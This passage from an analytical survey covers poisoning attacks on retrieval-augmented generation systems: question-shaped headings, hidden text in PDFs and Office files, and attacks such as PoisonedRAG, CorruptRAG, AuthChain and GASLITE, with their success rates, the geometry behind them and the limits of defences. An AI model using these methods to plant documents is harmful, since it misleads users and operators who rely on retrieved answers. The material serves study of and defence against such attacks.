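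Yang argues that the graders needed the titles to work out what a chunk was about. Removing the titles changed the ranking and also made the graders unreliable, so a difference in scores could come from either. This problem, which Yang calls the measurement trap, affects any experiment that alters chunks and then asks a language model to judge the altered text. Kuehlkamp and colleagues avoided it by marking where the evidence was in each document before the search. They scored each chunk by how much of that evidence it covered and ignored the words in its prefix.

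### What a heading could do for retrieval bait

An attacker can word a heading like the question they expect users to ask. If the system splits documents at headings, that heading opens a chunk. It opens every chunk beneath it if the system adds heading paths, which Kuehlkamp and colleagues say is common in production. We can infer from the studies above that this would raise a planted document's rank, but there seems to be no published experiment that compares how the same text ranks in embedding search with a question-shaped heading and with an ordinary one.

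In the simplified model of mean pooling, a chunk of nine sentences unrelated to the question has a cosine of 0 with it. If the system copies a perfectly matching heading onto the chunk, one part in ten matches, and the cosine rises to 1/√10, or 0.32. With only three unrelated sentences under the heading, it rises to 1/√4, or 0.5. A real heading would rarely match so well, and real sentences are rarely so unrelated, but a heading should matter more in a short chunk than in a long one.

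A heading could change a planted document's rank more than the small gains in the placebo study indicate. Every chunk in that experiment got a heading path, including those competing with the relevant chunk. The average gain in ranking quality can be small even if individual chunks change rank a lot, as the turnover in Yang's results suggests. Kuehlkamp and colleagues also rejected any Wikipedia question that shared a run of four words with its evidence, so that the test wouldn't just measure word matching. An attacker who uses query anchoring tries to create that kind of match.

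Yang's score on distractor questions, an adversarial category, fell by 16.7%. Yang suspects that title words pulled in the wrong chunks but didn't confirm it. If Yang is right, titles that help a retriever identify a chunk can also make it rank a chunk too highly when its title fits the question but its text doesn't.

Headings also give the attacker some control over where a document is split into chunks. If the system splits at headings, the attacker can start a new section for each expected question and keep it to one subject, whereas fixed-length chunking may leave a heading in the middle of a chunk, surrounded by other material. Kuehlkamp and colleagues merged sections of fewer than 60 tokens with their neighbours, but such a minimum limits the attacker only partly, because the neighbouring sections of a planted document are also the attacker's work. Some systems infer headings from visual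 formatting. *Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026) found that this method works on visibly formatted documents and fails on unformatted text. In such a system, an attacker could change the chunks just by making a line look like a heading.

The evidence is better for the fields that accompany a web page. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, built a search system over 171,003 web documents and attached each page's title, short description, headings and schema markup (structured data for search engines) to every passage of the page. A language model then rewrote selected documents using ten strategies, without seeing the question. When it rewrote only these fields, the share of questions with the document in the top 20 rose from 0.58 to 0.71 on average. When it rewrote only the body text, the share fell to 0.53.

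That system used keyword search. It ranked passages by each field separately and combined the rankings by reciprocal rank fusion, giving each field the same weight as the passage itself. With the usual constant of 60, a passage whose four fields all rank first would score 4/61, or 0.066, from the fields alone. A passage that ranks first on its text but hundredth on every field would score 1/61 + 4/160, or 0.041. An attacker who writes a page also writes its fields, so equal weights can give the attacker four strong rankings without a relevant passage. Kim and colleagues also tested an embedding retriever, but only with rewritten body text, so the size of the effect in embedding-based retrieval is unknown.

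A question-and-answer page would have many headings worded like searches. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) found that such pages influenced the answers of AI search services slightly less than other pages did. One explanation it offers is that the layout produces short, isolated replies with too little evidence for a longer answer. The comparison didn't control for length, quality or type of website, and it measured influence on answers rather than rank. Dense retrievers tend to favour short replies to narrow questions, so these pages might rank well but contribute little to the language model's answer.

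### Words that a human reader doesn't see

Visitors to a web page don't normally see its descriptions and schema markup, and documents can contain much more text that readers don't see. A PDF holds instructions for drawing the page and, separately, information about which characters the drawing represents, so that people can search and copy the text. The PDF standard doesn't require the two to agree, so an attacker can make a page look ordinary while extraction software produces different text from it.

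Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 ways to make the text a person sees differ from the text a model reads. Some add invisible text to the page, while others attach replacement text to visible words. Others leave every word visible but store the columns in a different order from the one a person would read. Each of the seven commercial AI services they tested was vulnerable to at least 12 of the 25, and the most vulnerable service to 21. Changing the reading order could move chosen words to the start of a retrieval chunk without hiding anything, but Liu and Ming didn't test the effect on rankings.

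Office files have the same weakness. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, examined ten programs that extract text from Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, and found 19 places where at least one program picked up text that readers can't see, and 12 others where at least one dropped text that they can. A system could avoid much of this by reading an image of each page instead, but Li estimates that text extraction is about a hundred times cheaper. Even image-based reading may not be consistent. One web service that Liu and Ming tested ignored the hidden text in short PDFs but picked it up in longer ones, possibly because it switched to text extraction.

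These two studies concern files that a user gives to an AI system directly. In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on the document loaders that feed RAG collections. Their attacks succeeded 74.4% of the time in 357 test scenarios across five popular loaders. They also reported high success rates on six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM.

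If hidden text survives extraction, the encoder receives it in the same string as the visible text and cannot tell the two apart, so hidden words affect a chunk's embedding just as visible words would in the same position. An attacker could therefore show human reviewers a sensible page and put the words that raise its rank in hidden text. With enough hidden text, an entire chunk could consist of words that don't appear on the visible page. In *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a test collection of matched clean and altered PDFs, the altered copies have hidden text on every page, which would spread it across the chunks of a long document.

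Hidden text also appears in published documents. *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack*, by the newsletter writer richturrin, describes transparent text on the cover and page 9 of an RWA.io report on bank deposits, and says that RWA.io was also surprised by it. The text was an instruction about what a summary should reflect, so it was a payload rather than an attempt to raise the report's rank.

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on RAG through web content, includes an optional step that neutralises hidden text and removes invisible characters before indexing. Without such a step, the keyword and embedding indexes both include whatever text the extraction software produces. An analyst who opens the original file to find out why it ranked highly may see nothing unusual, because the words responsible are visible only in the text the system stored.

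## What happens when a planted document repeats the question?

If a system uses the same encoder for questions and documents, a planted document that copies a question word for word gets the same embedding as the question. Their cosine similarity is 1, the maximum, so no genuine document can score higher, however well it answers the question. The attacker still has to add a payload while keeping the similarity high.

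### Five planted texts per question

PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues, builds each planted document from two parts produced separately. First, a language model writes a payload of about 30 words that supports a chosen false answer. The attacker tests the payload by giving it to a language model as the only context for the question, and asks for a new one if the model doesn't give the false answer. This took between one and three attempts on average. The attacker then puts the question in front of the payload. This black-box version requires no access to the retriever, the existing documents or the system's language model. In the white-box version, the attacker also uses the retriever's weights to swap words in the text and raise its retrieval score further.

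Zou and colleagues tested the attack on Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one text. They chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each set and planted five texts for each question. The system used Contriever to retrieve five texts and Google's PaLM 2 to write the answer. Each cell below gives the share of the five retrieved texts that were planted, followed by the attack success rate.

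| Planted text | Natural Questions (2.7 million texts) | HotpotQA (5.2 million) | MS MARCO (8.8 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and payload | 96%, 97% | 100%, 99% | 89%, 91% |
| Question only | 100%, 3% | 100%, 6% | 100%, 2% |
| Payload only | 48%, 69% | 99%, 100% | 36%, 57% |

Copies of the question took every place in the retrieved results but almost never produced the false answer. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, adding the question to the payload at least doubled the planted texts' share of the results. On HotpotQA, the payload ranked just as well without the question, perhaps because these questions name several people, places or works, and a text that answers one has to repeat most of those names.

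Across eight language models, the black-box version succeeded for 88% to 99% of questions. White-box access added little, and in one case (LLaMA-2-13B on MS MARCO) the success rate was lower with it (74%) than without it (91%). Zou and colleagues suspect that the word swaps slightly damaged the meaning of the text, and that an intact question also makes the language model more likely to give the attacker's answer.

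Even in a larger collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the black-box version still succeeded for 94% to 100% of questions. This makes sense if extra documents are rarely closer to a question than a text that contains it.

These success rates come from a setting that favors the attacker. The attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved five, so nearly all the retrieved text given to the language model was planted. When Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved texts were planted, the success rate rose with that number and became very high once it exceeded three.

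### One planted text per question

When only one of the top five texts is planted, the language model also receives four others, some of which may contain the correct answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran 50 Natural Questions searches without an attack and asked GPT-4o-mini which of the top five results were relevant. Most questions had fewer than three relevant results, so often only one or two texts contradict a single planted one.

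In their attack, CorruptRAG, the planted document also opens with a copy of the question. It then presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as newly confirmed, so the attacker has to know the correct answer. In a second version, a language model rewrites this text to sound more natural.

*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AuthChain, an attack that avoids copying the question. A language model lists the people, places and things the question mentions and how they are connected, then revises a passage until it covers all of them. The finished text also claims the backing of a suitable institution and gives a recent date, to make the model answering the question trust the text over its own knowledge.

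Both groups used Contriever with a top-k of five and compared their attack with PoisonedRAG limited to one text. The ranges below are attack success rates across four language models for Zhang and colleagues and six for Chang and colleagues.

| Attack with one text per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 52–69% | 60–83% | 55–69% |
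| CorruptRAG (both versions) | 85–97% | 84–98% | 85–96% |
| PoisonedRAG, tested by Chang and colleagues | 44–67% | 49–69% | 25–57% |
| AuthChain | 74–81% | 85–90% | 74–85% |

The two sets of tests aren't directly comparable. With GPT-4o on MS MARCO, one PoisonedRAG text succeeded for 61% of questions in the first set and 25% in the second, although the retriever and top-k were the same. The choice of questions and false answers may explain some of the gap.

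In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the single PoisonedRAG text reached the top five for 97% to 100% of questions, so ranking wasn't the main difficulty. CorruptRAG did better because its payload was more persuasive, not because the system retrieved it more often. A test on Natural Questions supports this. With the copied question moved from the start of the text to the end, the simpler version of CorruptRAG still reached the top five for 98% of questions, but its success rate fell from 97% to 78%. The order affected the language model but not the retriever, whose preference for the start of a text probably matters little when the text is so short.

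AuthChain's planted texts reached the top five results for 91% to 98% of questions, two or three percentage points less than PoisonedRAG's in the same tests. A planted text can therefore rank almost as well without repeating the question if it covers everything in it, and a filter that looks for copied questions could miss such a text.

### Why the match survives added text

In the simplified model of mean pooling, unrelated text dilutes a match quickly. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, found that real encoders often preserve a copied question better than this model predicts. Let f(q) be the embedding of a question q, and q ⊕ p the question followed by another text p. When the embeddings of q and p were close to orthogonal, adding p moved the embedding mostly at right angles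 to f(q):

$$f(q \oplus p) \approx f(q) + v, \qquad f(q)\cdot v \approx 0$$

The dot product of the question with the combined text is then f(q)·f(q) + f(q)·v, which is close to the question's dot product with itself. Xian and colleagues call this orthogonal augmentation. They measured it but did not prove that encoders must behave this way. For Contriever, a question's dot product with itself averaged 2.95, and adding text changed it by 0.05 to 0.13. For MedCPT, a retriever trained on medical searches, the average was 88.8 and the change was 0.4 to 1.6. If the encoders had simply averaged the two texts, adding an equal amount of unrelated text would have halved both dot products.

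Cosine similarity does fall, because adding v makes the vector longer. If v is as long as f(q), the cosine is 1/√2, or 0.71. If v is twice as long, it is 1/√5, or 0.45.

Despite that loss, a planted text can still outrank genuine documents, because they are often much further from the question. Xian and colleagues measured the angle between medical questions and the five nearest passages in a collection of textbooks. With Contriever, the angle averaged 69° to 72°, a cosine of 0.31 to 0.36, so a planted text at 0.45 would usually rank first. With MedCPT, it averaged 41° to 53°, a cosine of 0.60 to 0.75, so a planted text can lose much less similarity and still rank first.

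Texts on the same broad subject can have nearly orthogonal embeddings. Two random batches of medical exam questions were about 70° apart, although all the questions concerned biology and medicine. A planted document can therefore keep most of its similarity to the question even when its payload is on the same broad subject.

Xian and colleagues tested 225 combinations of three medical collections, three retrievers, five question sets and five kinds of added text. Some of the added text was unrelated to medicine, such as an invented student's contact details. Depending on the combination, the planted text ranked first or second for 58% to 100% of questions. The kind of added text affected this rate less than the question set did.

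Long questions were generally easier to exploit, as one would expect if the rest of a planted text dilutes a longer copy less. Questions from MedQA average 177 tokens, and planted texts reached the top two for 95% to 100% of them. BioASQ questions average 17 tokens, and with Contriever the rate was 58% to 64%. But length doesn't explain all the differences. PubMedQA questions are shorter than MMLU-Med questions (an average of 24 tokens versus 63), yet with MedCPT the planted texts did better on PubMedQA (89% to 99%) than on MMLU-Med (71% to 85%).

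The same geometry can help find planted texts, which are close to a question but in an unusual position relative to genuine documents. Xian and colleagues built a detector on this principle that caught over 98% of their planted texts. They set its threshold so that 5% of the clean reference documents exceed it. If other genuine documents exceeded it at the same rate, the detector would flag 100,000 of them in a collection of two million. It also needs clean reference documents for the questions the operator wants to protect.

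### Varying the text, the number and the attacker's knowledge

Sung and colleagues varied three things one at a time: what a planted document contains, how many are planted for each question, and how much of the question the attacker knows. They used all 623 test questions from SciFact and NFCorpus. Their payloads came from a benchmark of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text for a language model to follow.

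They compared BM25, BGE-small (a dense retriever with 33 million parameters), latent semantic analysis (LSA), and a hybrid of BM25 and LSA. LSA is an older method that condenses a document's word counts into a short list of numbers, here 64. The table shows the results when the collection contained five planted documents for the question, each a copy of the question followed by a payload. The five documents made up only 0.10% of SciFact and 0.14% of NFCorpus.

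| Retriever | SciFact nDCG@10, before and after | SciFact target exposure | NFCorpus nDCG@10, before and after | NFCorpus target exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.662 → 0.255 | 100% | 0.308 → 0.181 | 87.6% |
| LSA | 0.295 → 0.119 | 100% | 0.221 → 0.131 | 82.4% |
| Hybrid (BM25 and LSA) | 0.465 → 0.183 | 100% | 0.267 → 0.160 | 91.0% |
| BGE-small | 0.713 → 0.271 | 100% | 0.345 → 0.205 | 98.8% |

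BGE-small was the best retriever before the attack, but with five bare copies of the question, target exposure was 100% on both sets, and nDCG@10 fell to 0.269 on SciFact and 0.137 on NFCorpus. The SciFact average fell to 38% of its original value, close to the 36% that would remain if the copies pushed a single relevant document from first place to sixth.

Adding a payload to the copies barely changed the SciFact result (0.271 instead of 0.269), but on NFCorpus the score recovered from 0.137 to 0.205. A likely reason is that the payload dilutes the question more on NFCorpus. Questions there average only 2.5 content words, compared with 8.3 on SciFact, so the payload makes up most of the planted text. These counts exclude common words such as "the", very short words and words that don't occur in the collection.

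To check whether malicious text affects rankings differently from ordinary text, Sung and colleagues replaced each payload with snippets of the same length from irrelevant documents. BM25's scores hardly changed. With the hybrid, the payloads lowered nDCG@10 by 0.011 more than the snippets did on SciFact, and by 0.037 more on NFCorpus. LSA ignores words that never occur in the collection, so an instruction about emoji or translation may move an embedding less than a medical snippet does. The difference therefore doesn't show that retrievers favour malicious text.

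Adding more planted documents mostly worsened the ranking and did little to increase exposure. On SciFact, one planted document already gave 100% exposure with the hybrid retriever. Its nDCG@10 fell from 0.465 to 0.328 with one planted document, 0.232 with three and 0.183 with five. On NFCorpus, exposure rose only from 88.9% with one planted document to 91.0% with five.

An attacker may know what people will ask about but not how they will phrase it. Sung and colleagues simulated this with planted documents containing two or four content words chosen at random from the question, followed by the payload. The fairest test is on the 162 SciFact questions with at least eight content words, because two words can make up the whole of a shorter question. On these longer questions, two words were on average 19.9% of the content words, and five such documents gave a target exposure of 39.5%. Using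 four words, on average 39.7% of the content words, raised target exposure to 89.5%.

Exposure from two words was even higher on NFCorpus, at 84.8%, but two words covered all the content words in 57.6% of the questions there. All these results are for the hybrid of BM25 and LSA, and BM25 directly rewards shared words. Nobody ran the partial-knowledge test on BGE-small. The collections are also small. In a collection of millions of documents, many more genuine texts would contain the same two words.

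When five planted documents repeated the full question, the hybrid retriever's top ten results included both a relevant document and a planted one for 54.7% of SciFact questions. For the other 45.3%, they included a planted document but no relevant one. On NFCorpus, 54.5% of questions had both, 36.5% had a planted document but no relevant one, 0.6% had a relevant document but no planted one, and 8.4% had neither.

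Before the attack, the hybrid found a relevant document for only 66.3% of SciFact questions and 62.2% of NFCorpus questions. The planted documents reduced these shares by about 12 and 7 percentage points, so most of the cases without a relevant document would have occurred without the attack. Otherwise, the planted documents mostly pushed relevant ones lower in the top ten without removing all of them.

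Sung and colleagues also attacked every question at once, so that planted documents made up 22% of the SciFact collection and 31% of NFCorpus. Documents written for one question then appeared in the results for others. On SciFact, the average number of planted documents in the hybrid retriever's top ten rose from 5.0 to 6.3, although only five targeted each question. The share of questions with a relevant document in the top ten fell from 54.7% to 41.0%.

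With LSA on NFCorpus, 80.5% of questions retrieved a document planted for them, but 96.6% retrieved at least one planted document, and planted documents took 7.2 of the ten places on average. Target exposure alone would miss much of this damage. Spill-over was negligible when planted texts were rare. When Zou and colleagues added planted texts to a collection of 2.7 million, only 0.3% of 1,000 untargeted questions retrieved one, and no answers changed.

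### What filtering by word overlap costs

Query anchoring relies on repeating the question's words, so an operator could reject documents that repeat too many of them. Sung and colleagues gave each candidate an overlap score, the share of the question's words it contains, with rare words counting for more. They rejected every candidate that scored at or above a threshold and replaced the rejected ones with candidates from further down the ranking.

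At a threshold of 0.95, the filter removed every full copy of a question from the hybrid's results. This is an easy case, because a document that repeats the whole question scores close to 1. Without an attack, the filter lowered nDCG@10 only slightly on SciFact, from 0.465 to 0.440, but roughly halved it on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134. Almost any good document about a two-word question contains both words, so the filter also removed relevant documents.

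Planted documents with only four of the question's words are harder to remove. At a threshold of 0.95, their exposure was 78.0% on SciFact and 22.3% on NFCorpus. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 reduced it to 5.3% and 0.3%, but nDCG@10 without an attack fell to 0.082 and 0.065, which would make the system nearly useless. No single threshold worked well on both sets. AuthChain's passages would be similarly hard to remove, since they cover what the question mentions, as a good answer does.

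Sung and colleagues also tried maximal marginal relevance, a method that reorders results to avoid near-duplicates. Target exposure stayed at 100% on SciFact and 91% on NFCorpus. The method keeps the highest-scoring candidate in first place and reorders only the rest for variety, so it can push down a second copy of the question but not a copy that already ranks first.

### When can an attacker know the question?

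All of these attacks begin with a question the attacker expects someone to ask, but the attacker doesn't need its exact wording. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each target question five times while leaving the planted texts unchanged. On Natural Questions, the planted texts' share of the top five results fell from 96% to 83%, and the attack success rate fell from 97% to 87%. On MS MARCO, the planted share fell from 89% to 70% and the success rate from 91% to 79%. In Chang and colleagues' tests of AuthChain, rephrasing changed the success rate by at most six percentage points.

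Xian and colleagues say that rephrasing the question affects their attack only slightly, but their results vary more than that suggests. For MedQA, planted texts still reached the top two for at least 86% of rephrased questions. For MMLU-Med with MedCPT, the rate for one kind of added text fell from 81% to 52%.

A rephrased question asks for the same fact, but real users may ask a different question about the same subject. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a planted text for "What century do we live in?" that supports a false answer, the 19th. They argue that someone who asks "Are we living in the 19th century?" would still get the correct answer. They designed the second version of CorruptRAG to also work on related questions like this one.

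Conversation also makes a question less predictable. Chang and colleagues put three rounds of related dialogue before each target question and used GPT-3.5 to answer. AuthChain's success rate fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA, from 74% to 54% on MS MARCO and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. With one planted text, PoisonedRAG succeeded for only 16% to 27% of questions. Chang and colleagues suggest that the earlier dialogue contained evidence for the correct answer. The planted text could also have matched the longer input less well, and the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

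Xian and colleagues argue that attackers can predict questions in medicine, where questions follow standard patterns. They asked GPT-4 for 100 questions that doctors might commonly ask, planted a text for each, and reported an average success rate of about 92% with Contriever on PubMed abstracts. However, they searched with the same questions they had planted. The result shows that plausible medical questions are easy to attack, but it does not measure how often a guessed question resembles one that a doctor actually types.

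MedQA questions had the highest retrieval rates, but many are long case descriptions with a patient's age, symptoms, medication and test results. An attacker could copy such a question from a published exam but couldn't foresee the details of a new patient's case. Rephrasing the questions with GPT-4 doesn't test whether a planted document would be retrieved for a new patient, because the rephrased question still describes the same case.

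The assumption that an attacker knows the question is most realistic when many people ask the same short question, such as who runs a company or what a drug's side effects are. It is also realistic when software writes the questions from a template. If a bank runs the same ten checks on every new supplier, a supplier that learns the checks can fill in its own name and write a text for each one. An insider may be able to read past questions in a log. For two-word searches, which are common in NFCorpus, knowing the subject is almost the same as knowing the question.

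The assumption that an attacker can predict the question is weakest for long questions that depend on private facts and for questions that refer to earlier conversation. Some systems, such as OpenAI's file search, rewrite questions before searching, which adds some uncertainty because the attacker has to match the rewritten version. But rewriting might also turn many phrasings into one standard question, which would be easier to predict.

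An attacker who is unsure how users will word a question can plant texts for each likely version. At Zou and colleagues' rate of five texts per question, covering 20 versions of each of 100 questions would take 10,000 texts. An operator would more easily notice that many near-copies, so the attacker has a reason to look for a single text that ranks for many questions.

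## How can one document rank highly for many questions?

To make one document rank highly for many questions, an attacker can aim for a point in embedding space that is reasonably close to all of them. Copying every question into the document wouldn't work, because each copy would dilute the others. The more similar the questions are to one another, the closer the point can be to all of them.

### Aiming for the average

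Suppose an attacker wants one document to rank for m questions. The questions have embeddings q₁ to qₘ and the document has embedding d, all of length 1. The document's mean cosine similarity to the questions is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\cdot q_i = d\cdot c, \qquad c=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i$$

where c is the average of the question embeddings, or their centroid. The dot product d·c is largest when d points in the same direction as c, and it then equals the length of c. To find that length, take the dot product of c with itself. The sum has m terms that pair a question with itself, each equal to 1, and m(m − 1) terms that pair two different questions. If the average cosine between different questions is ρ, the best possible mean similarity is

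$$|c| = \sqrt{\frac{m+m(m-1)\rho}{m^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}}$$

For ten questions, the best mean similarity is 0.74 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.44 when ρ is 0.1. Questions on one subject tend to have a higher ρ than unrelated questions, so one document can get closer to all of them. As the number of questions m grows, the best mean similarity falls towards √ρ. This limit is 0.71 when ρ is 0.5, so covering thousands of questions on the same subject is only slightly harder than covering ten.

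To enter the top-k, the document must also score higher than the k-th best genuine document for that question. If the tenth-best genuine document scored 0.6 for every question, a planted document at 0.74 would reach the top ten and one at 0.44 would not. An attacker who can't see the collection doesn't know these thresholds, so Ben-Tov and Sharif maximise mean similarity instead. They found that passages with a higher mean reached the top ten for more questions.

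The document with the highest average similarity to a set of questions doesn't always rank highly for the most questions, though. Suppose ten questions fall into two groups of five, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 between questions in the same group and 0 between questions in different groups. A document aimed at the average of all ten scores 0.65 with each question, while a document aimed at one group scores 0.92 with its five questions and 0 with the rest. If the threshold for ranking highly is 0.7, the first document ranks highly for none of the questions and the second for five. Two documents, one aimed at each group, would cover all ten.

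An attacker who can plant several documents therefore has to decide how to divide the questions among them. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best division is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds it. In practice, attackers use k-means, a standard algorithm that groups points that are close together, and write one document for each group.

### The first attack on broad sets of questions

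Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, tried to make a few passages rank highly for almost any question. Earlier attacks on text retrieval had mostly changed a passage's rank for one question or a handful. Zhong and colleagues used the retriever's weights and a set of training questions to alter an ordinary passage. They replaced its tokens one at a time, keeping changes that raised its average similarity to those questions. The resulting passage was 50 tokens long and mostly meaningless.

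They then added the planted passages to the 2.6 million in the Natural Questions collection and searched with questions they hadn't used to write the planted ones. The table gives the share of these questions with at least one planted passage in the top 20 results.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever-MS (further trained on MS MARCO) | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
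| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR (trained on Natural Questions) | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the rate was at least 50% for every retriever Zhong and colleagues tested. The passages also worked in collections they weren't written for. The 50 Contriever passages reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions in a financial collection and 69.6% in a collection of debating arguments. But a passage written for one retriever almost never worked on another, so an attacker needed to know which retriever the system used.

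Most of these passages had no payload. In one test, Zhong and colleagues kept a conspiracy claim at the start of each passage and changed only the text after it. With Contriever, the success rate fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. A fixed payload leaves the attacker fewer words to adjust, and its meaning moves the embedding away from the target.

### Three levels of knowledge

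Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, GASLITE, always starts the document with a fixed payload, followed by about 100 tokens of optimised text. The optimisation again uses the retriever's weights to look for word changes that raise similarity, but it targets the centroid directly and changes several tokens per round.

It also checks that the finished passage survives being written out as text and split into tokens again, since some sequences of tokens don't. This matters because an attacker who edits Wikipedia can submit only text. Zhong and colleagues' method doesn't make this check, which is one reason it did worse in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests.

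One study tested nine retrievers on MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages against three kinds of attacker. The first knows the exact question, the second has a sample of questions on one subject, and the third has a sample of general questions and wants its document to rank highly for any question.

When the attacker knew the exact question, GASLITE's passage ranked first for all 50 questions on all nine retrievers. The payloads were toxic statements unrelated to the questions, and on their own they never reached the top ten. Appending the question to the payload was less reliable than GASLITE. The share of questions for which those passages reached the top ten ranged from 31% with ANCE to 96% with Contriever.

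For the second attacker, Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight subjects that recur in MS MARCO's questions, such as Harry Potter, vaccines, mortgages and Boston. Each subject had between 116 and 494 questions. The attacker received half of them, and the test used the other half. The third attacker received a sample of 25,000 questions on all subjects, and the test used about 7,000 others. The table shows how often at least one planted passage reached the top ten.

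| Retriever | Similarity measure | One subject, 1 passage | One subject, 10 passages | Any subject, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | Cosine | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
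| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

Ten passages make up about 1/880,000 of this collection, yet on six of the nine retrievers they reached the top ten for more than half the unseen questions on a subject. On three newer models, the average was between 20% and 53%. Ranking highly for unrelated questions was much harder, as the centroid formula predicts. Even with 100 passages, the rate stayed below 20% on every retriever except the two Contrievers.

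Popular questions recur in slightly different words, so some test questions may have closely resembled the attacker's sample. To check how much this helped, Ben-Tov and Sharif looked separately at the 30% of test questions least similar to the sample. The success rate fell from 64% to 57% for iPhone questions and from 72% to 59% for mortgage questions, so the passages worked on much more than near-copies of known questions. The attack sometimes did about as well with a sample of roughly 250 questions per subject written by a language model as it did with real questions.

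Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested the attack against strong competition. They invented a phone brand and generated 150 questions a shopper might ask, using half to write the attack and the rest to test it. The collection already had about 115,000 passages mentioning the iPhone or related terms, and they added 200 passages promoting rival phones, some of which answered such questions directly. Ten ordinary advertisements for the invented brand never reached E5's top ten. Ten GASLITE passages with the same advertisement reached it for 76% of the test questions, about as often as passages mentioning the iPhone (75%).

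Each passage took about an hour to produce on a single consumer graphics card. The attacker can reuse the passage until the system changes its encoder.

### What limits the attack?

A planted passage can fail to rank highly for many questions because no single point in the embedding space is close enough to them, or because the attacker can't find text whose embedding lands near the best point. To tell these causes apart, Ben-Tov and Sharif calculated how often hypothetical passages would rank highly if their embeddings lay exactly at the centroids of the question groups.

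When questions can be on any subject, 100 such ideal passages would reach MiniLM's top ten for only 1.3% of them. Real passages did so for 0.9%, so better optimisation would add little. With E5, the ideal passages would succeed for 47.1% of questions, while the real ones succeeded for 9.5%. With Arctic, the figures were 81.1% and 18.6%. The real passages' low success rates on E5 and Arctic are weak evidence of safety, because a better way of finding text for a given embedding could raise them several times over.

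Grouping the questions differently might give better results than the ideal passages, so they aren't a strict upper limit. For questions on one subject, GASLITE already achieved most of what ideal passages would, leaving less room for improvement.

### Why some retrievers are easier to attack

Ben-Tov and Sharif link the differences between retrievers partly to the similarity measure. With the dot product, unlike with cosine similarity, a passage with a long enough vector can outscore an exact copy of the question. For a question about the name of Hopalong Cassidy's horse, Contriever-MS scored the question against itself at 2.36, the best genuine passage at 1.97, and the planted passage at 4.29. A longer vector raises a passage's score for every question whose vector points in roughly the same direction, so one passage can rank highly for questions it matches only loosely.

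The table gives less support to a general rule that dot-product models are more vulnerable, because most of the apparent difference between the two measures comes from the two Contrievers. For attacks on one subject with a single passage, the other dot-product models, ANCE and mMPNet, averaged 27%, and the five cosine models averaged 26%. With ten passages, the averages were 58% and 52%.

An attacker may have little control over vector length in ANCE, because its last layer rescales the output. When the attacker knew the exact question, GASLITE raised the payload's average score by only 3% in ANCE, but more than sevenfold in Contriever. The best evidence that the dot product has an effect comes from comparing mMPNet with aMPNet, which started from the same pretrained model. mMPNet, which uses the dot product, was about twice as vulnerable as aMPNet with ten passages and five times as vulnerable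 with one. But the two models also differ in pooling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the similarity measure.

For the cosine models, Ben-Tov and Sharif point to anisotropy, which means that a model's embeddings cluster in a narrow range of directions. Even unrelated texts then have a high cosine similarity. In E5, the toxic payloads had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 with unrelated questions, compared with 0.02 in MiniLM.

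Crowding can help an attacker even though it also raises the scores of genuine documents. In a simple model, every embedding combines a part common to all texts with a part specific to that text, and the common part gives any two unrelated texts a cosine of ρ. A planted document whose embedding has only the common part has a cosine of √ρ with every question. A genuine document scores ρ + (1 − ρ)r, where r is the cosine between its specific part and the question's.

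In a crowded space, a planted document about no particular topic can outrank a moderately good answer to any question. For example, if r = 0.4 and ρ = 0.64, the genuine document scores 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.4 ≈ 0.78, while the planted one scores √0.64 = 0.8. In a well-spread space with ρ = 0.04, the genuine document ranks higher, scoring 0.42 to the planted one's 0.2.

This fits the results for E5 and MiniLM, but Ben-Tov and Sharif claim only that anisotropy and the similarity measure correlate with vulnerability. Their nine models also differ in training data, pooling and size. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without crowding, then attack both versions.

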